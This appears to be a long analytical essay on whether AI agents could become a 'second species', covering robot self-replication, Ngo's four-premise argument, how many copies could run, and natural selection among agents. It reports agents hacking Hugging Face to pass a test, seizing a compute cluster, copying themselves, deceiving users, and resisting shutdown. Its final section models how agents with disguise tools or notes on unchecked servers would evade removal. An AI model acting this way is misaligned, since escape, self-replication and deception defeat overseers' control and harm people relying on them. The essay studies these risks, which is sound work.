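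Replacement chips come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains more than 100,000 parts. The suppliers of those parts need metals, chemicals, electricity and transport. A robot workforce would have to do all of this work and also repair its own robots.

Current robots are a long way from that. Figure's humanoids succeeded in just over half of their trials at three chores they had practiced, and the best language models could hardly load a dishwasher. Data centers would be easier than homes, because designers could lay them out to suit robots, as they have already done with warehouses and ports. Robots might replace broken servers fairly soon, but it will probably be much longer before they can make and maintain the machines in a chip factory.

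An AI wouldn't need the entire supply chain to survive for a few years, though. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years. Electricity would be the more urgent problem. A stockpile of chips and a solar farm that robots could maintain might keep a small population of AIs running for years, but that population couldn't grow much.

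### How fast robots could build more robots

A robot fleet that grows by 50% a year doubles in about 1.7 years. The number of software copies can double as soon as computing power is available, and in Palisade Research's tests, each copy took an hour or less. Going from one to a million takes twenty doublings, which would take software less than a day at one doubling per hour and the robot fleet about 34 years.

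This contrast holds only while there are spare computers. Once those are in use, the number of copies can grow only as fast as people or robots build data centers, or as fast as developers find ways to run models on less hardware.

Alt and colleagues discuss the possibility of an "industrial explosion", in which robots build and maintain other robots with little human help, but give no figures. The best-known estimates are in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought. They argue that AI could first increase physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Fully automated factories could then reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Much later, they think, microscopic machines might reproduce themselves in days or weeks.

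The one-year figure depends heavily on how long machines take to pay back the work that went into them. Suppose a set of robots, with all the factories and mines they need, takes T years to build an equal set, and the machines last L years on average. Then

doubling time = ln 2 / (1/T − 1/L)

If T is one year and L is five, the stock doubles in about ten months. If T is three years, doubling takes more than five years. If T is five, the stock doesn't grow, because machines wear out as fast as the robots replace them. Nobody has measured T for a complete industrial system, since none has run without people.

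Any work that robots can't do would also hold back growth. If people still had to do 10% of the work and couldn't do it any faster, the same workforce could support at most ten times the original output, however many robots there were. Automating another 9% of the work, leaving people with only 1%, would raise the limit to a hundred times.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to very rapid growth. They concluded that AI able to replace human labor broadly could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times faster, but that high confidence in this was unwarranted. They left open how strongly governments would regulate and how much physical bottlenecks would matter.

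Chip factories in the United States often take three years or more to build, so robots would have to build them much faster than people do for the whole system to double every year. Waymo's plan to expand its fleet fivefold by the end of 2027 is little evidence of how fast such a system could grow, because people and existing factories will make the cars.

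## The argument that AI would be a second powerful species

Factories that built and repaired everything they needed would be easy to compare to living things. Many people already make that comparison for software. *Homo Agenticus*, a set of notes from 2026 on how agents behave in organizations, calls agents a new species because they are a new kind of economic actor, with the same model acting as worker, buyer or auditor. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* uses "species" to mean an intelligence more capable than people, which is a more alarming idea.

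### What "species" can mean

Biologists usually define a species as a group whose members can interbreed and have fertile offspring. AI agents don't breed, so this definition doesn't apply to them, just as it doesn't work for bacteria. The comparison therefore has to rest on properties that wild species have and products normally lack.

| Property | What would count for AI | Nearest case by late 2026 |
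|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals of its own | Aiming at something that nobody assigned | Agents that broke into Hugging Face, though to pass an assigned test |
| Obtaining resources | Getting money or computing power that nobody provided | Agents that took control of a computing cluster at OpenAI |
| Reproducing | Setting up working copies that can do the same | Agents that copied themselves on instruction, onto easy targets |
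| Adapting | Changing to suit new conditions and passing the change on | Agents that left notes and tools for later agents |
| Spreading without being bought | Running on machines whose owners didn't choose it | An AI worm in an isolated laboratory |
| Competing with people | Taking something that people want for themselves | An assistant that removed a gym customer from a waiting list, for its user's benefit |

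A brown rat has all six properties. A dairy cow has several, but it lives only where a farmer chooses to keep it. There are more than a billion cars, but a car has none of the properties, so large numbers alone don't make something comparable to a species.

The checklist measures how closely agents resemble a wild species, not how dangerous they are. Rats are a wild species, but they have never threatened human control of the world. An AI system might take control without being able to reproduce, because companies already start thousands of copies of a system whenever they have work for it.

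### From Butler's letter to the gorilla problem

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter from the writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* traced the descent of machinery from the lever to the great steamships and argued that people were building the creature that would succeed them as ruler of the earth. Butler thought machines evolved because people kept the useful ones, a choice that played the role of natural selection. He compared the small bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a rudimentary organ, because it was left over from a broad base that had once kept the hot pipe off the table.

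Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. People would be fairly comfortable, since machines would need them to supply fuel, make repairs and build new machines. The letter is inconsistent about how long machines would need people to reproduce. It first says they always would, then allows that they might come to reproduce by themselves because people would want them to. The second view now looks more accurate, since agents have copied themselves when researchers instructed them to. Butler ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved.

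In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester to expect machines to take control at some stage. Russell (2022) explains this prediction in *If We Succeed*. People have power over other species because they are more intelligent. They will build systems more intelligent than themselves, and will then have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than they are.

Russell calls this the gorilla problem. His 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, defines it as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) explains the comparison. Humans and gorillas had common ancestors roughly ten million years ago and still share almost 98% of their genes, but they have since evolved very differently. When people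 and other animals want the same land, people usually get it, even if they have nothing against the animals.

### Ngo's four premises

The gorilla problem is a question, and one could answer it with "yes, easily". Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, offers the most detailed case for a worried answer. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, calls it the second species argument and divides it into four premises, each of which has a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

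1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than people.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. As a result, they will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo was most confident about greater intelligence, then about the loss of control, then about conflicting goals, and least confident about large-scale goals. Each judgment assumes that the earlier premises are true. Premises that are individually likely can still leave the conclusion in doubt. For example, someone who gave them 95%, 65%, 75% and 85%, in the order of the list, would give the whole argument about 39%. (Ngo gives no percentages.)

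### Whether AI will be much more intelligent

Ngo defines intelligence as skill at understanding the world that carries over to new tasks. Ngo contrasts this with electricity, which is powerful and general but needs an engineer to design each use. Humans can do jobs that neither evolution nor childhood trained them for, because they reuse skills they learned elsewhere. Language models already looked more like humans than like electricity in 2020, because GPT-2, an early model trained only to predict text, did well at other language tasks. The evidence has grown since, most recently with language models that can control robots.

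Some critics doubt that "more intelligent than people" means anything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can be plotted as a rising curve only if all minds fit on one scale. Russell agrees that they don't fit on one. A search engine remembers very well but can't plan, while a chess program plans very well but can't remember, so there will be no single moment when AI overtakes humans.

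Russell still worries about AI, and he is right that the two views are compatible. The argument depends on AI being better at the tasks by which people keep control, not on a single scale of intelligence. Those tasks presumably include strategy, science, persuasion, war and running large organizations. A calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but threatens no one, as AI Impacts notes, because arithmetic is too small a part of those tasks.

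On this narrower test, the record of 2026 is uneven. Agents are much better at hacking and other work with checkable answers than at judgment. *Homo Agenticus* reports that they often follow the polished surface of a situation and miss what matters in it. The premise is therefore still a forecast, though a fairly good one given the pace of recent progress. Agents' weak judgment is little reassurance for people who want to keep control, because an advantage in hacking and AI research could help AI systems acquire the abilities they lack.

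### Whether agents will have large-scale goals

The main support for this premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal is, the agent will usually achieve more of it by staying in existence, gathering resources and improving its abilities. Ngo accepts this only for agents whose goals are large enough to benefit from these steps, which excludes a planner that only has to book one flight.

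Ngo also distinguishes what developers select a system to do from what the system aims to do. Insects, for example, maintain complex societies without understanding what their behavior achieves. Ngo lists six traits for judging whether a system has its own goals, and a system can have each trait to a greater or lesser degree. The agents behind the July 2026 attack are a useful test case, although they appeared six years after the list.

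| Trait | Meaning | The July agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Strong: they worked out how a scorer would view their actions |
| Planning | It considers many courses of action, including long ones | Strong: some projects outlasted the agents that began them |
| Consequentialism | It chooses plans by their outcomes | Fairly strong: many saw a limit and crossed it, and a few refused |
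| Scale | It cares about effects far away and far in the future | Weak: nearly all wanted to pass a test |
| Coherence | It is united behind one plan | Mixed: they shared out work and also blocked one another |
| Flexibility | It changes its plans when circumstances change | Strong: they built a new message board after losing the old one |

A calculator would score zero on everything in this list, and a navigation program would score slightly above zero on consequentialism because it routes drivers around traffic.

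The older objection to this premise was that nobody would need to build such agents. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, that AI could speed up its own development through automated research without any generally intelligent agents. Ngo takes the possibility seriously. Goals and desires may be harder to build than scientific skill, which would fit Moravec's paradox, the pattern that what people find hardest is often easiest for AI. A model might then be able to answer questions no human can without having goals or desires of its own.

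Ngo replied that economic pressure would favor agents because they are more useful, and he was right about that. Companies went on to build agents even though their question-answering systems sold very well. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the July attack to be persistent and to collaborate.

It is still unclear whether agents will develop large-scale goals. In ordinary use, they show almost the opposite of the behavior Ngo worries about. *Homo Agenticus* describes them as rule-abiding to the point of passivity, with identities that come from their prompts, memory and permissions. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* mostly waited for people to start things. Ngo expects goals to grow as they carry over from training to the wider world, as they did in humans. Evolution never selected people for caring about events centuries away, yet some devote their lives to them. An agent rewarded for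 collecting resources in a small simulation might similarly come to want as many resources as possible. This could happen, but so far the evidence is an analogy with a single species, humans.

The argument may not depend on AIs having large-scale goals. Ngo observes that humans took over the world without planning centuries ahead, because many individuals each invented a slightly better tool or explored slightly farther. If that is right, many agents with modest ambitions could gradually displace people too.

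### Whether those goals will conflict with ours

Human wishes are complicated, and developers can't write them all down. Russell compares the problem to a story about a genie, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two. A very capable system can go wrong by pursuing an objective its makers specified badly, even if it never develops a will of its own. Ngo adds that developers of current models don't really specify goals but reward behavior during training, which shapes the system's motives in ways nobody can fully predict.

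The July attack fits Russell's description well. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, and the agents broke into another company's servers to get a passing grade. But the conflict was over their methods, because they had no known aim that people would object to in itself. There is less evidence for Ngo's premise, which is about what AIs want.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, should aim for "robust reasonable compliance" rather than a love of humanity. This seems an easier and better target than human values, since a system that reliably follows reasonable instructions doesn't need a complete theory of the good. Ngo similarly allows that an agent whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never seek power, however capable it became.

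Obedience is difficult to make robust. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a ban made OpenAI's o4-mini model copy itself much less often but didn't stop it. ChatGPT's usual setup can also make break-ins much rarer, but a company that runs millions of agents will still see rare failures. According to *Homo Agenticus*, even obedient agents can together produce an organization that nobody wanted, because each tends to do its assigned job well and ignore the institution around it.

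These are reasons to expect frequent small conflicts. Whether those conflicts would amount to the kind Ngo describes depends mostly on the previous premise, because an agent with a small goal has limited reason to seek things people don't want it to have.

### Whether people would lose control

Ngo thinks misaligned AIs would win control through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. How easily they could do so depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people restrict them, and how well governments and companies cooperate.

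AI Impacts collects some objections to the claim that greater intelligence leads to control. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them. A person alone in a forest has little power over a gorilla, so humans may owe their position less to individual brains than to the knowledge they store and pass on through culture.

The point about culture is a good one, but it redirects the worry more than it removes it. Language models start out with much of what people have written down, and the July agents developed shared conventions within days. If culture matters most, a large group of moderately capable agents could be more dangerous than one brilliant agent. The danger would then depend largely on how well such groups work together. *Homo Agenticus* is pessimistic about this, since an agent can handle its own step without seeing the whole system.

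Another objection is that rival companies and governments will all have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs on every side prefer to cooperate with one another against people. That is true, but it is a lot to assume that they would. Karnofsky also expects warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because civil wars have warning signs too and still start quickly. The warnings of 2026 support both sides, since OpenAI missed several of them but locked up the model after the attack.

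*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, which deliberately leaves out hedges, gives the most direct version of the opposing view, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. As long as AI needs people to supply power, chips and repairs, it has a strong reason not to destroy them. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly for the same reason. But a species can survive without being in control, as gorillas have, so someone could accept the essay's claim and still agree with Ngo's conclusion.

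### How many copies could run

Part of the case for this last premise is about numbers. Karnofsky argued that AI would not need to be smarter than people if there were enough of it, because a developer could reuse the computing power that trained a model to run a huge number of copies. Computing work is measured in operations, single additions or multiplications. If training takes C operations and one copy needs r operations per second, then

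copies that could run for a year = C / (r × 3.15 × 10^7)

where 3.15 × 10^7 is the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 per second to run. That gives about 320 million copies, or roughly 6% of the world's five billion people of working age.

Actual training runs are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, in February 2025. It expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Suppose the largest runs now use ten times as many operations, or 10^27.

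Running a copy may also take less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, with two operations per parameter, needs 10^13 operations per second to produce 50 tokens a second. Companies rarely publish these figures for their best models, so this estimate is a guess.

A developer could also run copies on all its chips, rather than only on as much computing power as it used to train one model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI puts the world's at around 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates one H100 at about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. The last two rows of the table assume that chips running copies reach a fifth of that speed.

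| Computing power | Copies at 10^13 operations per second | Copies at 10^14 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, 10^30 operations | 3.2 billion | 320 million |
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| Training run of 10^27 operations | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 67 million | 6.7 million |
| All AI chips in the world | 790 million | 79 million |

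With current training runs, Karnofsky's method gives between 32,000 and 3.2 million copies, at least a hundred times fewer than the original estimate. But the method now understates how many copies a developer could run. On the assumptions in the table, OpenAI's chips could perform 10^27 operations in about 17 days, so a single training run is a small part of what the company can compute in a year.

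The figures for OpenAI's chips roughly match an independent estimate. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, calculated that the company could run tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed.

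How much the number of copies matters depends on the job. No company today could run nearly enough copies to outnumber the human workforce, even if it stopped serving customers and used every chip it had. But according to *Counting AGIs*, between thousands and tens of thousands of people have driven recent progress in AI. Even the smallest figure in the table would match that workforce if each copy could do a researcher's job, which so far it can't.

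### What the comparison adds without argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a much shorter version of the argument in an essay of January 2024. Its premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." By the same reasoning, chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Carlsmith likes the intuition but calls the logic "very far from airtight". For example, comparing AI to arriving aliens leaves out the fact that humans build the AI.

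That difference is large, because developers can train AI, read its reasoning, test it in a sealed laboratory or decide not to build it, while gorillas could do none of this with early humans. The advantage depends on how well developers use it, as the ignored alerts before the July attack showed.

Carlsmith also objects that the story contains only conflict. Meeting a new kind of mind could also call for curiosity and care, and an AI might be a fellow creature as well as a tool or a competitor. The essay compares two documentaries. In one, a diver patiently befriends an octopus. In the other, an activist who loves grizzly bears lives among them for thirteen summers, until a bear kills and eats him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith draws no simple moral from this, but warns that AI will be harder to read than a bear, because developers train it to seem human and it may have reasons to seem more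 human than it is.

The word "species" also suggests a common will, with all AIs on one side and all people on the other, and Karnofsky's scenario simply assumes that the AIs coordinate. The members of a real species seldom all act together, and humans certainly don't. Ngo expects that competition during training would make a group of AIs less united. But instances that run from the same weights are more alike than the members of any animal species, so they might reach the same conclusion without discussing it. The July agents did cooperate on a large scale, but they had the same kind of test to pass. It's unclear what would unite a shopping agent, a coding agent and a drone from three different companies.

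The comparison with a second species also leaves out the AI's owners. If a government or a company used obedient AI to dominate everyone else, most people would lose control of their future even though no AI was misaligned. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whoever has it, and that people who find a rogue AI implausible wrongly dismiss the whole risk. This seems a fair criticism of how people use the second species argument, but not of Ngo, who says it doesn't cover every danger.

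The argument's least visible assumption is that AIs would have a drive to survive. Ngo concedes that the argument may rely too much on treating AIs like people, and that humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. Animals have this drive because the ones without it left fewer descendants, a history that language models don't share. Several of the July agents gave up their own runs when others asked. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a threat of shutdown made little difference to how often o4-mini copied itself.

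An agent might still avoid shutdown because it can't finish a task once somebody has turned it off. This motive is weaker than an animal's drive to survive, since it disappears when the task is done. The motive would become much stronger if, over many generations, agents that happened to preserve and copy themselves left more copies than the others.

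## Whether AI agents could evolve by natural selection

Natural selection gave animals their drive to survive without anyone intending it, and it might do the same for AI agents. They wouldn't need to be very intelligent for this to happen. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates and exploits the mammals it infects (*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). But selection acts only on populations that meet certain conditions.

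### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population must vary, their offspring must inherit some of that variation, and the inherited differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. These conditions don't require genes or living cells, so a population of AI agents could meet them. An agent's offspring would be new working copies of it, and several of its parts could play the role of genes.

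| Part of the agent | How it comes to vary | How a copy inherits it | How it could lead to more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers or users train the model further, or merge two models | Exactly | More people download the model |
| Prompt | A person or an agent rewrites it | Exactly, until the next rewrite | Owners reuse prompts that make money |
| Memory | The agent adds notes as it works | Only if someone or something passes on the files | The notes say where a copy can run |
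| Tools | A person or an agent edits the code | Exactly, if the copy gets the code | One of the tools can rent servers |

All instances of a model share the same weights, so weights are easy to inherit but vary little. Agents' memories begin to differ within the first hour of work, but many are lost when the job ends. Selection among today's agents would therefore act mostly on prompts, notes and tools, which can change in minutes.

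Agents also have two advantages over animals. A copy can inherit what its parent learned. It can also take useful code from an agent it isn't descended from, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

A population can evolve even if its members can't reproduce by themselves, so AI agents could evolve even though most of them can't reproduce and a company has to start every instance. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a hypothetical pond with widely spaced reeds and a mat of bacteria around each one. A mat eventually grows too heavy and dies, and cells from another mat drift over and start a new one. The new mat resembles the one its cells came from, and mats that last longer have more chances to seed others. The mats therefore evolve, although only the spacing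 of the reeds makes them separate units. Agents can evolve in much the same way if a company shuts down its worst ones and copies the prompts of its best ones.

### Selection in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created a population of this kind on purpose. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

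One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, while the other charged them one unit for every token they wrote and had no fine for mistakes. At the start, agents answered 37% of problems correctly and wrote about 310 tokens per problem. The average agent therefore lost a little over 200 units a round in either market and would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

Accuracy rose to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, agents came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell to 10%, although nothing in the rules rewarded wrong answers. The model has to write out its working to get such problems right, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

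The agents didn't know the rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they can't have planned any of this. In a neutral version, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone tends to make prompts more thorough. Selection may therefore explain only part of the 94% accuracy. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because it went against this tendency.

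Real customers would soon stop using a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. They might not notice a similar decline in accuracy in legal summaries or security reviews, because checking that work can take nearly as much effort as doing it.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, had already argued that markets would select for much worse traits than bad arithmetic. The argument in Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, runs roughly as follows:

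1. Companies and armed forces compete, and those that hand more decisions to AI agents will beat those that hold back.
2. The agents will vary, because users will give them different goals and limits. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, and a less responsible one might tell it not to get caught.
3. Agents with weaker limits have more options, so they will usually do better. Other companies will then copy them.
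4. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, and the forces that make people cooperate may not work between people and AI.
5. The most influential agents will therefore be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

"Selfish" here describes behavior that promotes an agent's own survival and spread with little regard for people, whether or not the agent has any feelings about them.

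Hendrycks (2024) states his conclusion more confidently than its premise. In his lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety*, he writes that natural selection "may be" a dominant force in AI development, but that future agents "will" have selfish tendencies.

The first two steps have held up fairly well since 2023, as agents have begun hiring staff and running shops. The third holds only when breaking rules gives an agent an advantage. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users, so its dishonesty helped stop it from spreading. But this kind of selection works only against dishonesty that someone notices.

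Step four is the weakest, because an agent that breaks the law to enrich its owner is dangerous but still serves its owner. To be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, it would have to spread even when its owner didn't want it to. Hendrycks expects agents to become selfish by influencing the people who choose between them. They might persuade their overseers that an off-switch is a liability, or become so entangled with power grids and people's personal lives that nobody dares to turn them off. Once AI systems also design the next generation, the original developers' intentions would matter less and less. Hendrycks thinks this could happen fast, because many generations of AI could pass in minutes.

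Natural selection could plausibly lead people to lose control of AI agents, but only if the agents were already good at manipulating people and had some tendency to protect themselves. Selection could then strengthen that tendency, but market competition doesn't fully explain how it would arise in the first place.

### Controlled breeding and feral AI

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It describes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control which systems reproduce. In the "ecosystem" scenario, success depends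 on an open environment and human control erodes. The three researchers think selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

The first scenario doesn't reassure them either. Farmers bred animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, such as coat color, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, adds that AI and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually take things people need to survive.

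Boudry replied in PNAS and at greater length online. He had developed his position with the philosopher Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions. But *The Selfish Machine* points out that those conditions require only that differences in reproduction aren't random, whatever their cause, so wolves and poodles both meet them. Boudry and Friederich think AI is like the poodle, because people decide which systems get copied and mostly want obedient, helpful ones. AI would become feral only if it reproduced without human supervision, which they agree would be dangerous.

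Boudry isn't worried by intelligence alone. People have selected chess computers for skill for decades, and the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control than before. In Boudry's view, a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess skill does not help an agent get around a security system. The skills developers want in a coding agent are largely the ones that the July 2026 agents used to break into Hugging Face, so developers could make agents harder to control without selecting for ones that try to escape.

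There is better evidence that breeders can hold back harmful competition. Rainey describes an experiment with small communities of red and green bacteria, in which the green ones grew faster. Green took over every community within 35 rounds when the researchers chose at random which communities would reproduce, but both colors survived when they chose the communities with the most even mix. However, the researchers could easily see what they were selecting for, and developers often can't.

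### What the PNAS exchange leaves in dispute

That problem is central to *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). As AI grows more complex, people will have to judge it by its outward behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. By a rough statistical rule, a system that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%. At a million jobs a day, that would be about 3,000 failures daily.

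In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. That is true, but a developer who misses a dangerous trait may release it in every copy of an AI agent, whereas a breeder who missed one had only a few bad dogs.

Boudry and Müller and colleagues also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings mimic something else deceives in the biological sense, because genes for better mimicry leave more copies, whereas a model's future doesn't depend in this way on whether it fools a user. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry's distinction still matters for prediction, because selection will make deception more common only if deceptive systems leave more copies than honest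 ones.

Boudry has the better case so far on how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues write that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves without authorization. But the two studies they cite mostly tested agents that had instructions to copy themselves, and the agents in the second study broke into deliberately vulnerable machines. These tests show that agents have much of the skill needed to replicate, but not that a population of them is reproducing in the wild.

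The remaining disagreement is about precaution. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution has its own harms. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID caused far more of them. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve an exception.

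Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and few people would lose anything from one, so their disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. It would matter much more for the demand, in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research statement, for "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. Such control would probably end openly downloadable models, with all their uses, and that loss is hard to justify without some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, which neither side gives.

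Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for a regulator to apply. They suggest asking of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" A lineage is a line of descent in which changes persist and accumulate. To answer, an assessor would check five things:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances by itself
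- whether prompts, memories, tools or other parts persist from one copy to the next
- whether something changes those parts, such as further training or self-modification
- whether rewards, test scores, sales or success at evasion affect which versions survive
- whether it can reach the outside world, for instance through a browser, cloud servers or robots

The middle three correspond closely to Lewontin's conditions. The first and last help to show whether the process could continue without people.

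### Four cases

The same questions give quite different answers for systems that already exist.

| Case | What varies | What gets inherited | What determines which versions multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Short computer programs | The program's code | Competition for memory and processing time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | The agent's code | Scores on tests that people chose |
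| Open-weight models | Versions that users have altered | Weights | The choices of many users |
| Hugging Face agents | Notes, tools and methods | Whatever other agents picked up | For the agents, mostly how many OpenAI launched |

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, is the clearest case of natural selection in software. Programs in a closed environment copied themselves with occasional errors, and nobody chose which ones survived. Boudry reports that parasites evolved, then parasites of those parasites, and that they entered arms races with their hosts. Simple programs can therefore evolve to exploit one another without any intelligence. But Tierra's programs copied themselves from the start, in an environment built for that purpose.

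The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, uses far more capable programs. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Successful versions join the archive and can have descendants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the system as an example of recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version of a system helps to produce the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. But Boudry points out that its agents succeed by fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises that people selected, so this is still controlled breeding. The breeding would no longer be controlled if the agents could change the tests or start copies outside the archive.

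Open-weight models are harder to classify. Thousands of people train them further, merge them and share the results, and popular versions have more descendants. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because no one is in charge. Boudry compares this process to the history of dogs and crops, which countless people bred for their own purposes. Such varied purposes might make AI as a whole less likely to become selfish.

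Boudry's comparison fits better because people still choose each version. But a trait can spread without anyone choosing it. If someone plants a hidden trigger in a popular model, every version built on that model may inherit it, just as wrong answers spread along with short ones in the simulated market.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 varied in their notes, methods and budgets. One passed its findings to a successor, and agents running on another model later used material the attackers had left behind. Natural selection also requires success to lead to reproduction, but an agent that made a discovery did not get more instances, because OpenAI had decided how many to launch. These conditions fit the agents' methods better than the agents themselves. Conventions such as signing messages spread from one agent to another, in something like cultural evolution. Most of that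 culture was lost when the message board disappeared, but whatever survives in files or on public websites can shape later agents, even if no agent copies its weights.

### How imperfect removal favors evasion

Defenders might try to remove agents that started to reproduce without permission. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect control would select most strongly for traits that help agents escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

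The effect can be large even if very few agents are good at evasion to begin with. Say that 1% of copies have a trait that gives them a 90% chance of surviving each round of removal, and the other 99% have a 50% chance. After n rounds, the evasive share is

share = 0.01 × 0.9^n / (0.01 × 0.9^n + 0.99 × 0.5^n)

After ten rounds this comes to about 78%. Defenders who removed half the population in the first round would by then remove only about 19% with the same effort.

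If the agents don't reproduce, the defenders would have cut 100,000 copies to about 450, and a few more rounds would remove most of those. But suppose that each survivor also makes one new copy every round. The ordinary copies then stay at 99,000, because the new copies exactly replace the ones removed. The evasive copies grow by 80% a round, from 1,000 to about 357,000, so a defense that was strong enough to contain the original population would fail even though it had not weakened.

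Natural selection works only if copies inherit whatever helped the original agent survive. That could be a change to the weights, a tool for disguising activity or a note about which servers nobody checks. Agents that survived only by luck have no advantage to pass on, so their copies would again face a 50% chance of survival. If every agent has the same weights, prompt, notes and tools, selection has nothing to act on.

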